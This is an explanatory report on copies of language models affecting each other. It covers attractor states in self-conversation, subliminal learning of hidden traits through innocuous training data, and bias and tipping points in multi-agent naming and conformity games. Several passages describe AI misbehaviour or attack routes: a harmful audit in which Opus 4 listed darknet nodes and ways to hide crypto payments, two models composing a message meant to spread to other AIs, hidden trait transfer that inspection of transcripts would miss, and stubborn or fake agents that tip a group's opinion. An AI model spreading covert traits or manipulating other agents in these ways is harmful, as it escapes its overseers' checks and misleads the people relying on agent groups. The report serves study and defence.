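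The optimizer account explains little about shared factual mistakes. Two systems that search for correct answers would agree when they succeed, but their goals alone don't explain why they would choose the same wrong option. The account is more relevant to mistakes in the goals themselves. In the red-door example, two developers could each end up with an agent that seeks red things, and a panel of those two agents would approve the same wrong plan. Answers to multiple-choice questions cannot show whether models share such a mistaken goal.

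## Copies that talk to each other or train on each other's output

Models that never interact can still make the same mistakes. Models that exchange text can also change each other's behaviour, in two ways. In a conversation, each reply enters the other instance's context $h$ but leaves the policy $\pi$ unchanged, so the effects end with the session unless someone saves them. When a developer trains one model on text that another wrote, the trained model's $\pi$ changes, and the effects last as long as the weights do.

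### Two instances of Claude in open conversation

The best-known example of the conversational route is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Testers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic calls this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an *attractor* is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points.

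The 90–100% figure is for talk about consciousness. Anthropic gives no figure for the spiritual ending beyond "most". Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained the same emoji 2,725 times. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025), the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path, though their flavour and exact endpoints differed.

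When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually had not produced any spiritual content. Giving Opus 4 a task had a weaker effect. In automated audits that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of these interactions, Opus 4 began by listing darknet nodes and ways to hide cryptocurrency payments, and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

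### How a slight lean compounds

Scott Alexander (2025) proposed an explanation that doesn't assume the model has a hidden interest in religion. Suppose a model's replies are always slightly warmer than the messages they answer. Instance A opens with a slightly warm greeting. Instance B, with that greeting in its context, matches the tone and adds a little more warmth, and A then does the same. A human user would normally interrupt this by changing the subject, but a copy has the same tendency and adds to the warmth.

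A simple formula shows how large the effect can get. Let $x_t$ be the strength of some tone in reply $t$, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let $b$ be the amount the model adds by itself and $k$ the fraction of its partner's tone that it carries over. Then

$$x_{t+1} = b + k\,x_t ,$$

and if $k$ is below 1, the conversation settles at $b/(1-k)$. With $b=2$, it settles at 4 if $k=0.5$, at 20 if $k=0.9$, and at 100 if $k=0.98$. A test that sends one neutral message to one instance would measure 2 in all three cases. Even a short conversation can hide the difference. Starting from a neutral opening, the tone after 7 turns is about 10 for $k=0.9$ and 13 for $k=0.98$, but after 30 turns it is 19 and 45. This could help explain why instances that were free to leave, and did so after about 7 turns, usually stopped before the emoji.

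In real conversations, a reply depends on the whole transcript and not just on the last message. Some traits also don't build up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of a model discuss controversial topics for 20 turns without assigned sides, and asked for their opinions after each turn. The opinions settled at a different level for each model and did not grow steadily more extreme. In the formula, $k$ for opinions seems to be well below 1, at least in those discussions.

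### What newer models do

Spiritual bliss appeared in only a few generations of Claude. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, opening with variants of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's.

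The newer models also got stuck, but in different ways. Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6's did so 66% of the time. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the two instances remained coherent but kept returning to their inability to end the conversation. Some pairs began with a small project, such as writing a sonnet together, but dropped it within a few turns. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes no self-interaction test, so the comparison stops at Mythos Preview.

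When copies of other companies' models talk to each other, their conversations end differently. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a researcher in the MATS training programme let copies of various models talk for 30 turns from five different openings. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures, whatever the subject. When asked to talk about climbing, its two instances discussed how gyms grade their routes, offered to tailor advice for each other, and ended up repeating word for word the same two slogans about local grades. Grok drifted into word salad. Five openings per model is a small sample, and the descriptions are one person's reading of the transcripts.

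### Pairs of different models

If each model has its own typical ending, what happens when two different models talk? Ko and Geiping compared debates between copies with debates between different models, using 20 topics and 20 turns per debate. They converted every reply into an embedding and measured where each model ended up. For a model A paired with B, they define the *pull* towards the partner as

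$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' final replies when each debates its own copy, and $m_{A|B}$ is A's final reply when it debates B. A pull of 0 means that A ends at its usual place along the line between the two, and a pull of 1 means that it ends level with B's usual place. The average pull was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, so Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

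The formula for compounding predicts this kind of asymmetry. Suppose A has $b=40$ and $k=0.2$, so two copies of A settle at 50, and B has $b=1$ and $k=0.9$, so two copies of B settle at 10. When A and B talk to each other, A ends at 49 and B at 45. B moves almost all the way to A because it copies more of what it reads.

The size of the pull is hard to interpret. If all the final replies were scattered at random around one common point, with equal spread, the formula would still give a pull of about 0.5, because the random part of $s_A$ appears in both brackets of the numerator. A model whose final replies vary a lot will also look easier to influence. Ko and Geiping's measure of how distinct the models' final replies are has a similar problem. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. This ratio can never fall below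 1, and two models with the same distribution of final replies would score 2, yet Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. Four of their eight models score below 2.

The stronger evidence comes from recognisable habits. Another model scored each reply for traits such as flattery and comments on the conversation itself. In debates between copies, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for such comments, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Models paired with Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did with their own copies, and more than the partners of any other model did. Anthropic's separate test also suggests that this habit is typical of Haiku, since half of its free conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

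Pairs of different models can also produce behaviour that neither model is known for. In one exchange from the MATS project, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour, wrote a covenant in its honour and composed a message meant to spread it to other AIs. Sonnet then pointed out that they were repeating themselves, and the conversation shrank to a few symbols.

### Prompts, weights or the loop

These endings could come from the prompt, the trained weights, or the feedback loop itself. The evidence suggests that all three contribute, but to different parts of the result.

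Prompts can have little effect on where a conversation ends up. The MATS researcher gave GPT-5.2 a list of rules against designing frameworks, versioning ideas or writing code. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the instances were building a decision procedure again. Setting climbing as the topic as well kept the instances on that subject, but their conversation still became a detailed diagnosis of how a climber's grip fails. Ko and Geiping found similar end regions whether they told the instances to argue for and against a proposal or simply to discuss it. However, *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) found that the way DeepSeek V3's conversations ended depended heavily on the conversations used to start them. About a fifth of those starting conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of sensual endings.

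The weights seem to determine which ending a model reaches. Anthropic used the same procedure for each Claude model in its comparison and got different endings. The MATS researcher also tested OLMo, an open model, at several stages of its training. After 6,000 steps of supervised training on example dialogues, the two instances in every run ended up repeating the same stock phrases. Later training on preferences between replies made the conversations much more varied, and by step 2,300 of reinforcement learning, four of five runs ended in short, meditative exchanges. The researcher guesses that long self-conversation weakens the effects of assistant training, so the model behaves more like the underlying text predictor. That fits the early repetition, but it doesn't explain why the meditative endings became more common as post-training continued.

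The loop explains why the conversation gets stuck at all. Ko and Geiping cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own text and soon alternated between two versions. The model had no partner and could not choose its subject, yet it fell into the same kind of cycle. A useful further test would have one instance write both sides of the conversation as a script, removing only the labels that put each partner's words in the user's slot. If the script reached the same ending, the second instance would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the labels would be part of the cause.

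The way these conversations end may not show what the models prefer, even though no one else guides them. A commenter on the MATS post points out that people finish a bowl of crisps in front of them even when they are full and would feel better if they stopped. Anthropic is also unsure whether the differences are personalities or only trained habits of style.

### Subliminal learning

Training on another model's output can pass on a trait even when the text shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with open models:

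1. The researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers train a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways, and count how often it names a cat.

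*Subliminal Learning Across Models* retells the most famous case, in which the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 and the trait was a love of owls. Nief and colleagues give figures for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers under its default opening instructions and up to 97.9% under different ones.

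A teacher model can also pass traits to a student through data other than numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also used chemical symbols, random word fragments, solutions to school maths problems and Python code. It found that related traits tend to shift together, so a student whose teacher loves one animal may come to like similar animals too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the prompt-reading part of an image generator, and the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than before.

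### The theorem on a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how meaningless data could carry a trait. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and something then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student takes one step of gradient descent to make its outputs match the teacher's on some set of inputs $x$. Let $J(x)$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If training minimises half the squared difference with learning rate $\eta$, the student's weights move by

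$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's shift, and it points partly along that shift whenever the shift affects the outputs for those inputs. The formula doesn't require the inputs to be related to owls.

For example, a network might have one weight $w$ that affects both the numbers it generates and its preference for owls. Strengthening the teacher's preference for owls raises $w$ from 1 to 1.1, which also changes its numbers slightly. Training a student that starts at $w=1$ to match those numbers will raise its own $w$, which also strengthens its preference for owls. If the student were a different network, in which the numbers and the preference depended on separate weights, it could match the numbers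 perfectly without any change in its preference.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) isolates the same mechanism in a small experiment with handwritten digits. A teacher network has two sets of outputs that share most of their weights, and only one set is trained to recognise digits. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher is then trained to copy only the other set, on inputs of random noise. The student's training includes no digits or labels, but it still learns something about recognising digits.

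The theorem assumes a shared starting point, a small shift in the teacher and a single small step by the student, but real training takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, with no guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's shift. A teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the shift. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that in the digit experiment the alignment remained weak but positive throughout training and contributed causally to what the student learned.

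Another gap separates the theorem from most of the animal experiments. In Nief and colleagues' procedure, the teacher's love of cats comes from a prompt, so the teacher's weights don't change and $\Delta$ is zero. The student's weights have to change to imitate the effect of a prompt. The theorem suggests why this might be possible, but doesn't prove that it is.

### Replications and limits

Subliminal learning replicates, but it depends on details of the training. Most of the open-model experiments use LoRA, a common method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The *rank* of the add-on limits how complex a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer is strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappears when they train all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*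 (2026) also found no transfer when training all the weights, in any of three models. It found that transfer appeared reliably with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, even when the student learned the numbers about equally well.

These failures do not contradict the theorem, even though full training by plain gradient descent is the case that resembles it most closely. The theorem guarantees only the direction of the first step, so a student can move towards the teacher by an amount too small to notice. The digit experiments work without LoRA, so the effect does not depend on it, but a visible change of preference in a language model may often require LoRA.

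The trait also depends on the context in which the student learned it. Nief and colleagues trained students with one system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and tested them with another. The table shows how often the students mentioned wolves at rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
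| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained under the name ChatGPT mentioned wolves almost every time when the prompt used that name and almost never when it used Qwen. The other two students' 19–20% in the last column is probably what the ChatGPT prompt produces anyway. When Nief and colleagues switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared in students trained under that name. Someone who tested such a student with the wrong prompt would conclude it had learned nothing.

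Results also vary between models and traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found the effect nearly absent in one of the three models it tested. It could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers the training service those experiments used. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that data can contain information about the teacher's instruction even when training on them barely changes the student's behaviour. Two Llama students barely changed, but a search over possible prompts could still roughly recover the instruction from the number sequences.

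### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as, in effect, a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern of digits, from which only a network with the same connections can recover the preference. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

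More recent work has found exceptions, though the clearest comparison shows much weaker transfer between model families than within one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same difference.

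Transfer is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry much more information than the words the teacher picked. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for trees and colours passed this way between Pythia models of different sizes, and to or from a model of another family. This suggests that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly required.

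Traits also pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can pass on a liking for Catholicism, New York City or Stalin. But prose can contain faint clues that a careful reader would notice, and commenters on the post disagree about whether a strong model could filter them out. If it could, the effect would be ordinary learning from subtle evidence.

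Copies of a model are the population most exposed to hidden transfer because they share a starting point by definition. A developer who trains a model on transcripts from thousands of its running copies meets the main condition for hidden transfer, and checking the transcripts for visible problems would not be enough to rule it out.

### Drift over several generations

The experiments above cover one teacher and one student, but training can also form a chain. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on synthetic data generated by other models, and the output of today's models may end up in the training data of later ones. If each generation keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of a trait and its own training adds an amount $c$, the strength of the trait follows

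$$s_{g+1} = c + \lambda\,s_g ,$$

which is the formula for conversation with generations in place of turns. If nothing renews the trait and $\lambda=0.5$, only an eighth of it remains after three generations. If every generation adds a little, the trait settles at $c/(1-\lambda)$, which can be much larger than what any one developer put in.

The results on different base models suggest that $\lambda$ for hidden traits is small when a company trains a new model from scratch and larger when it keeps updating the same one. Visible habits, such as a style of praise, can pass between different base models because any model can learn them from the text, so they are more likely to survive a long chain of models. One-generation experiments cannot show how far either kind of trait would drift.

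### Which accounts anticipate each route

The simulator account fits the conversational route well. A transcript of two AIs greeting each other warmly with nothing to do is unusual, and a predictor will continue it the way the most similar texts continue. Ko and Geiping describe a version of this idea from the blogger Nostalgebraist (2025), who regards the assistant as an underspecified fictional character. Without a human to respond to, the character might settle into whatever its training reinforced most. Drift is therefore likely under this account, but nobody could have used it to predict that Opus 4.1 would end in cosmic celebration and Opus 4.6 in single emoji without knowing how their post-training differed.

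The shard account explains some of the details better. When two copies talk, each one's thanks arrive in the other's user slot and trigger the polite replies that post-training rewarded there, so the goodbyes never end. GPT-5.2's instances kept offering to tailor a plan for a nonexistent user. If the account is right, endings should also change with each stage of training, as they did for OLMo. The optimizer account explains less. Anthropic observed that the models lacked direction without an outside objective, whereas a system with a strong goal of its own would be expected to pursue it during the 30 free turns.

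The simulator account has difficulty with copies that train on each other's output. The persona selection model treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character, but no ordinary reader would take a list of three-digit numbers as evidence of a love of owls. A defender could reply that the numbers are evidence to this particular network, in which an owl-loving character happens to write slightly different numbers. That would fit the finding that related traits shift together. But the explanation then depends on accidental features of the weights, which cannot be inferred from the content of the text.

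The shard account did not predict the transfer either, though it fits the form of the learned trait. A preference that appears under the name ChatGPT and vanishes under the name Qwen is very close to the definition of a shard. The optimizer account does not explain why a trait would pass through numbers, but the theorem is a reason for concern under that account, because it does not restrict what the shift $\Delta$ does. In principle, the shift could encode part of an objective as easily as a preference for owls. Testing for a transferred objective would be harder than counting favourite animals, because it would first require a way to find the objective in the teacher.

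## Groups that settle on a choice their members did not prefer

In the drifting conversations, two instances could each read everything the other wrote. In a larger group, an instance may meet many partners briefly and remember only the last few. Such a group can still settle on one shared choice, sometimes one that its members did not prefer when researchers tested each one alone. This is called *collective bias*.

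### The naming game

Most of the evidence comes from the *naming game*, a simple model of how a group could come to share a word without anyone deciding on it. It goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995, and researchers have since run it with human volunteers. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it. Each agent is an instance with its own memory, and one encounter works like this:

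1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of allowed names in random order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record gives both players' words, whether they matched, and the points the agent earned.
3. Both agents choose a name at the same time. A match earns each of them 100 points, and a mismatch costs each of them 50.
4. The program adds the encounter to both memories and deletes the oldest one if there are now more than five.

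Under the instructions, each player aims to maximize its own points, given how its co-player behaves. The instructions don't mention a larger group, and no agent earns points for agreement outside its own pair. Under the interaction rule $R$, each agent therefore passes one word to one partner and keeps five encounters in memory.

Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents with a choice of ten letters, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted time in *population rounds*, each with as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of every model settled on a single letter, and all except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

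Agreement is not very surprising, because in the data for Llama 3.1, an agent whose first encounter was a match repeated the same letter 99.4% of the time, and one whose first encounter was a mismatch switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. But each model's groups settled on certain letters more often than others, which needs explaining because interchangeable letters should win equally often.

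### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

Individual agents' existing preference for those letters could explain some of these results. When agents can choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly choose A on their first move, and the group settles on A. But some groups were biased even though their members' first choices showed no significant preference. In the clearest case, agents could choose only Q or M. None of the four models significantly favoured either letter in 5,000 to 10,000 first choices, yet in 40 games per model the groups settled on one letter more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues call the letter that groups favour *strong* and the other *weak*.

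They traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the agents' third encounter. The table compares pairs of memories that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage in both columns.

| The agent's first two encounters | Chooses M when "the word" is M | Chooses Q when "the word" is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches; the second partner said the word | 84.8% | 45.1% |
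| A match on the other word, then a partner who said the word | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch in which the partner said the word, then a match on it | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches on the word | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Averaged over these eight memories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time. The gaps are large only in the first two rows, where the agent's partners have chosen each letter once, so its memory gives little reason to prefer either. Llama 3.1 tends to choose M in such ties. Later partners therefore encounter M more often and choose it in turn, which increases its lead.

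So the members are unbiased only in the sense that a single agent tested with an empty memory shows no preference. The model's policy $\pi$ already favored M for other memories. Interaction between agents creates those memories and compounds the preference.

### Committed minorities

Once a group has settled on a word, it normally keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable the agreement is by filling every agent's memory with one word and then adding agents that always said the other. These added agents are a *committed minority*, and the smallest committed minority that converts the rest of the group is the *critical mass*. In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

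The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's agreed word ranged from 2% in Llama 3 groups, or one agent in 48, to a majority of 67% in Llama 2 groups. Overturning the strong word took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weak word switched to the strong one without any committed agents. The gap between models partly reflects different set-ups, because the Llama 3 groups had 48 members with a memory of three encounters, while the others had 24 members with a memory of five.

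Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that results like these could come from training data. A model may recognise a coordination game and repeat whatever worked because its training data describes players doing so, which would make agreement trivial. The same team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They asked several models whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population, and the models assumed one opponent in every response. They also point out that if every agent kept the first word that worked, different pairs would get stuck on different words and the group would never agree. A memorised script also would not explain why a committed minority can overturn an agreement.

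The reply is more convincing about bias than about agreement. A habit of copying partners, learned from ordinary text, could be enough to produce agreement, and the authors accept that models may have such habits before the game starts. But research on coordination games treats the labels as interchangeable, so learning that research alone would not explain why a model favoured M.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

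The Q and M experiments covered one group size and words with little meaning. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied both. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family on eleven word pairs known to be sensitive to social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

Querying a model at every encounter would be too expensive for large groups. But with two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have only

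$$1+4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5 = 1{,}365$$

different memories. Flint and colleagues showed each memory to the model once, recorded the probability it gave to each word, and had simulated agents choose according to these stored probabilities. The simulations closely matched games in which the models themselves chose the words.

They then compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the results of 1,000 games among 24 copies. There were three kinds of difference:

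- **Amplification.** With "American" and "Mexican", agents initially leaned towards "Mexican", and the groups settled on it more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Induction.** With "White" and "African", agents were neutral at first, but the groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** With "straight" and "gay", agents initially preferred "straight", but most groups settled on "gay".

Each example occurred in both Llama and GPT-4o groups. Earlier mathematical versions of the naming game, in which each agent's preference stays the same whatever it remembers, produce only amplification. The other two outcomes occur only when agents' preferences change with their memories, as Llama 3.1's did with Q and M.

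The favoured word also depended on the model. All four models made nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". For each pair of words, Llama groups chose the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups of this size showed only mild collective bias.

### Why the size of the group matters

Larger groups are more predictable. In one comparison, GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African" using the same policy at every group size. Groups of 3 settled on "African" 59.9% of the time. The figure was 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for groups of 100, and 100% to three significant figures for groups of 1,000.

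Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains this as a contest between chance and a systematic lean. In his model, each agent holds a probability for every word. A speaker picks a word according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that word:

$$x_{\text{listener}}' = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{listener}} + \alpha\,y .$$

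Here $x$ is the list of an agent's probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the word the speaker chose and 0 for the others. The speaker sends one word instead of its full probabilities, so a listener can mistake an arbitrary choice for evidence. The listener may then repeat the word to another agent, which takes it as further evidence. If speakers could send their full probabilities, a perfectly neutral group would stay neutral.

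In a group of $N$ agents, one message moves the group's average by at most $\alpha/N$. Over a round of $N$ messages, a small consistent bias adds up to about the same total for any group size. Random variations partly cancel out, so their total shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a hundred times more agents, the random variation falls to about a tenth, so a bias too weak to matter in a small group can decide the outcome in a large one. Tanaka also ran naming games with GPT-4o in which agents earned no points and chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied between games with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

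The group size at which the result becomes certain varies widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while results for Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" still varied at around 10,000 agents. Group size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama agents prefer "straight" on their first move, and the reversal to "gay" appears only in groups of 6 or more. A developer who tested a group of five before deploying fifty would misjudge which word the larger group favours.

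### The mean-field approximation

For very large groups, luck averages out and one equation can replace the simulation. Flint and colleagues use a *mean-field approximation*, which treats each agent as meeting the population average. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, where $k$ is one of the 1,365 possible memories. Then

$$\dot{x}_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j \;-\; x_k ,$$

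where $\dot{x}_k$ is the rate at which that share changes, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The sum adds up every kind of meeting that produces memory $k$, weighted by how common that meeting is. The term $-x_k$ subtracts the agents that had memory $k$ and have since had another encounter. When gains and losses balance for every memory, the shares stop changing and the group has reached a *fixed point*.

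An invented example with a much simpler memory shows how the method works. Suppose agents remember only the last word they saw. After seeing A, they choose A with probability 0.9. After seeing B, they choose A with probability 0.2. If a share $x$ of the group currently chooses A, the share in the next round is

$$x' = 0.9x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.2 + 0.7x .$$

Suppose also that agents with empty memories choose A with probability 0.4. The share choosing A then rises from 0.40 to 0.48, 0.54 and 0.58, and settles at two thirds. A test of first choices would show that the members prefer B by 60 to 40, yet the group ends up preferring A by two to one. This happens because agents that have just seen B switch to A twice as often as agents that have just seen A switch to B. If $x$ is the share choosing A, it stops changing when equal numbers switch each way, which means $0.1x = 0.2(1-x)$, regardless of the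 first choices.

The toy group never fully agrees, and it has only one fixed point because its equation is a straight line. The equation for the naming game multiplies shares together, so it can have several fixed points. Agreement on either word is a fixed point, but it lasts only if it is *stable*, meaning that small disturbances die out. Flint and colleagues found that agreement on the strong word was stable for most combinations of model and word pair, and that in some of these, agreement on the other word was stable too. When both are stable, the starting mix determines which word wins, and a large group that begins with empty memories ends up agreeing on the strong word.

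The equation also explains why some groups fail to agree. Large Llama groups never settled on "less" or "more". Agreement on either word is unstable, so the group keeps moving away from it.

### Groups in which agents have fixed neighbours

The mean-field approximation assumes that any agent can meet any other, but in real deployments an agent usually exchanges messages with a few particular others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored policies of the same four models to run 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours.

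Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, where the words were "she" and "he", "she" won 95% of games among 1,000 agents when any two agents could meet, and every game in larger groups. When each agent had exactly four neighbours, "he" won 71% of games among 1,000 agents and every game among 100,000. Random noise can't explain this reversal, because it became more reliable as the groups grew.

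Network structure had more effect on speed and stability. With four neighbours each, agents in some groups took up to twelve times longer to agree. Sparse networks also let Llama groups reach agreement on one of the two word pairs that large well-mixed groups had failed to settle. This depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, which correlates their memories. The mean-field equation ignores that correlation.

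The critical mass depended heavily on the position of the committed agents. On the most uneven network, where a few agents (the *hubs*) had many more neighbours than the rest, the median critical mass was 16% when committed agents took random positions, 3% when they occupied the hubs and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. Hubs had more influence because they took part in more encounters. Agents in the best-connected band had about 55 neighbours on average and those in the lowest band about 4, so the hubs took part in roughly 12 times as many encounters. For most of the models, groups on networks were also easier to convert than well-mixed ones, so an estimate of critical mass from a well-mixed simulation may be too high.

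### Conformity and tipping points

Agents in the naming game have a reason to copy each other, because matches earn points, but models also follow a majority when they have nothing to gain. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and a hundred pairs of opposed opinions, from "gun control" against "gun rights" to "cats" against "dogs". The groups usually had 50 agents. At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it a shuffled list of everyone else's current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and was not shown its own previous answer.

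Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that $m=1$ means everyone holds the first and $m=0$ means an even split. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\}.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from $-1$ to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ measures the agent's own bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the others and with an external magnetic field.

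A group governed by this curve settles where $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. If $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is small enough, two stable values of $m$ satisfy this equation, and at one of them most agents hold the opinion that the model is biased against. The limit on $h$ is

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}\,.$$

For example, with $\beta=2$ the limit is about 0.27. An agent with $h=0.2$ chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. But if about 72% or more of the group start with the second opinion, the group settles with about 94% of agents holding it. With $h=0.3$, which is above the limit, the group would settle on the first opinion from any starting split.

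The experiments fitted this prediction well. Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification". When 90% of agents started with "biological sex classification", almost all the groups stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always returned to renewable energy. According to the formula, a group could get stuck on the opinion its model disfavours for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

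A temporary push can therefore have a permanent effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that supported gender self-identification, waited for the group to switch, and then removed them. The group kept its new opinion, although no agent remembered anything. The only record of the change was the agents' current opinions, which each agent read and then helped to maintain. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect when the topic was energy.

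The formula also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group. In the worked example with $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, it takes about 20 for every 50 ordinary agents. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% was enough in some cases. An attacker may not need any real agents, because a model shown an invented list of opinions has the same context as one shown a real list.

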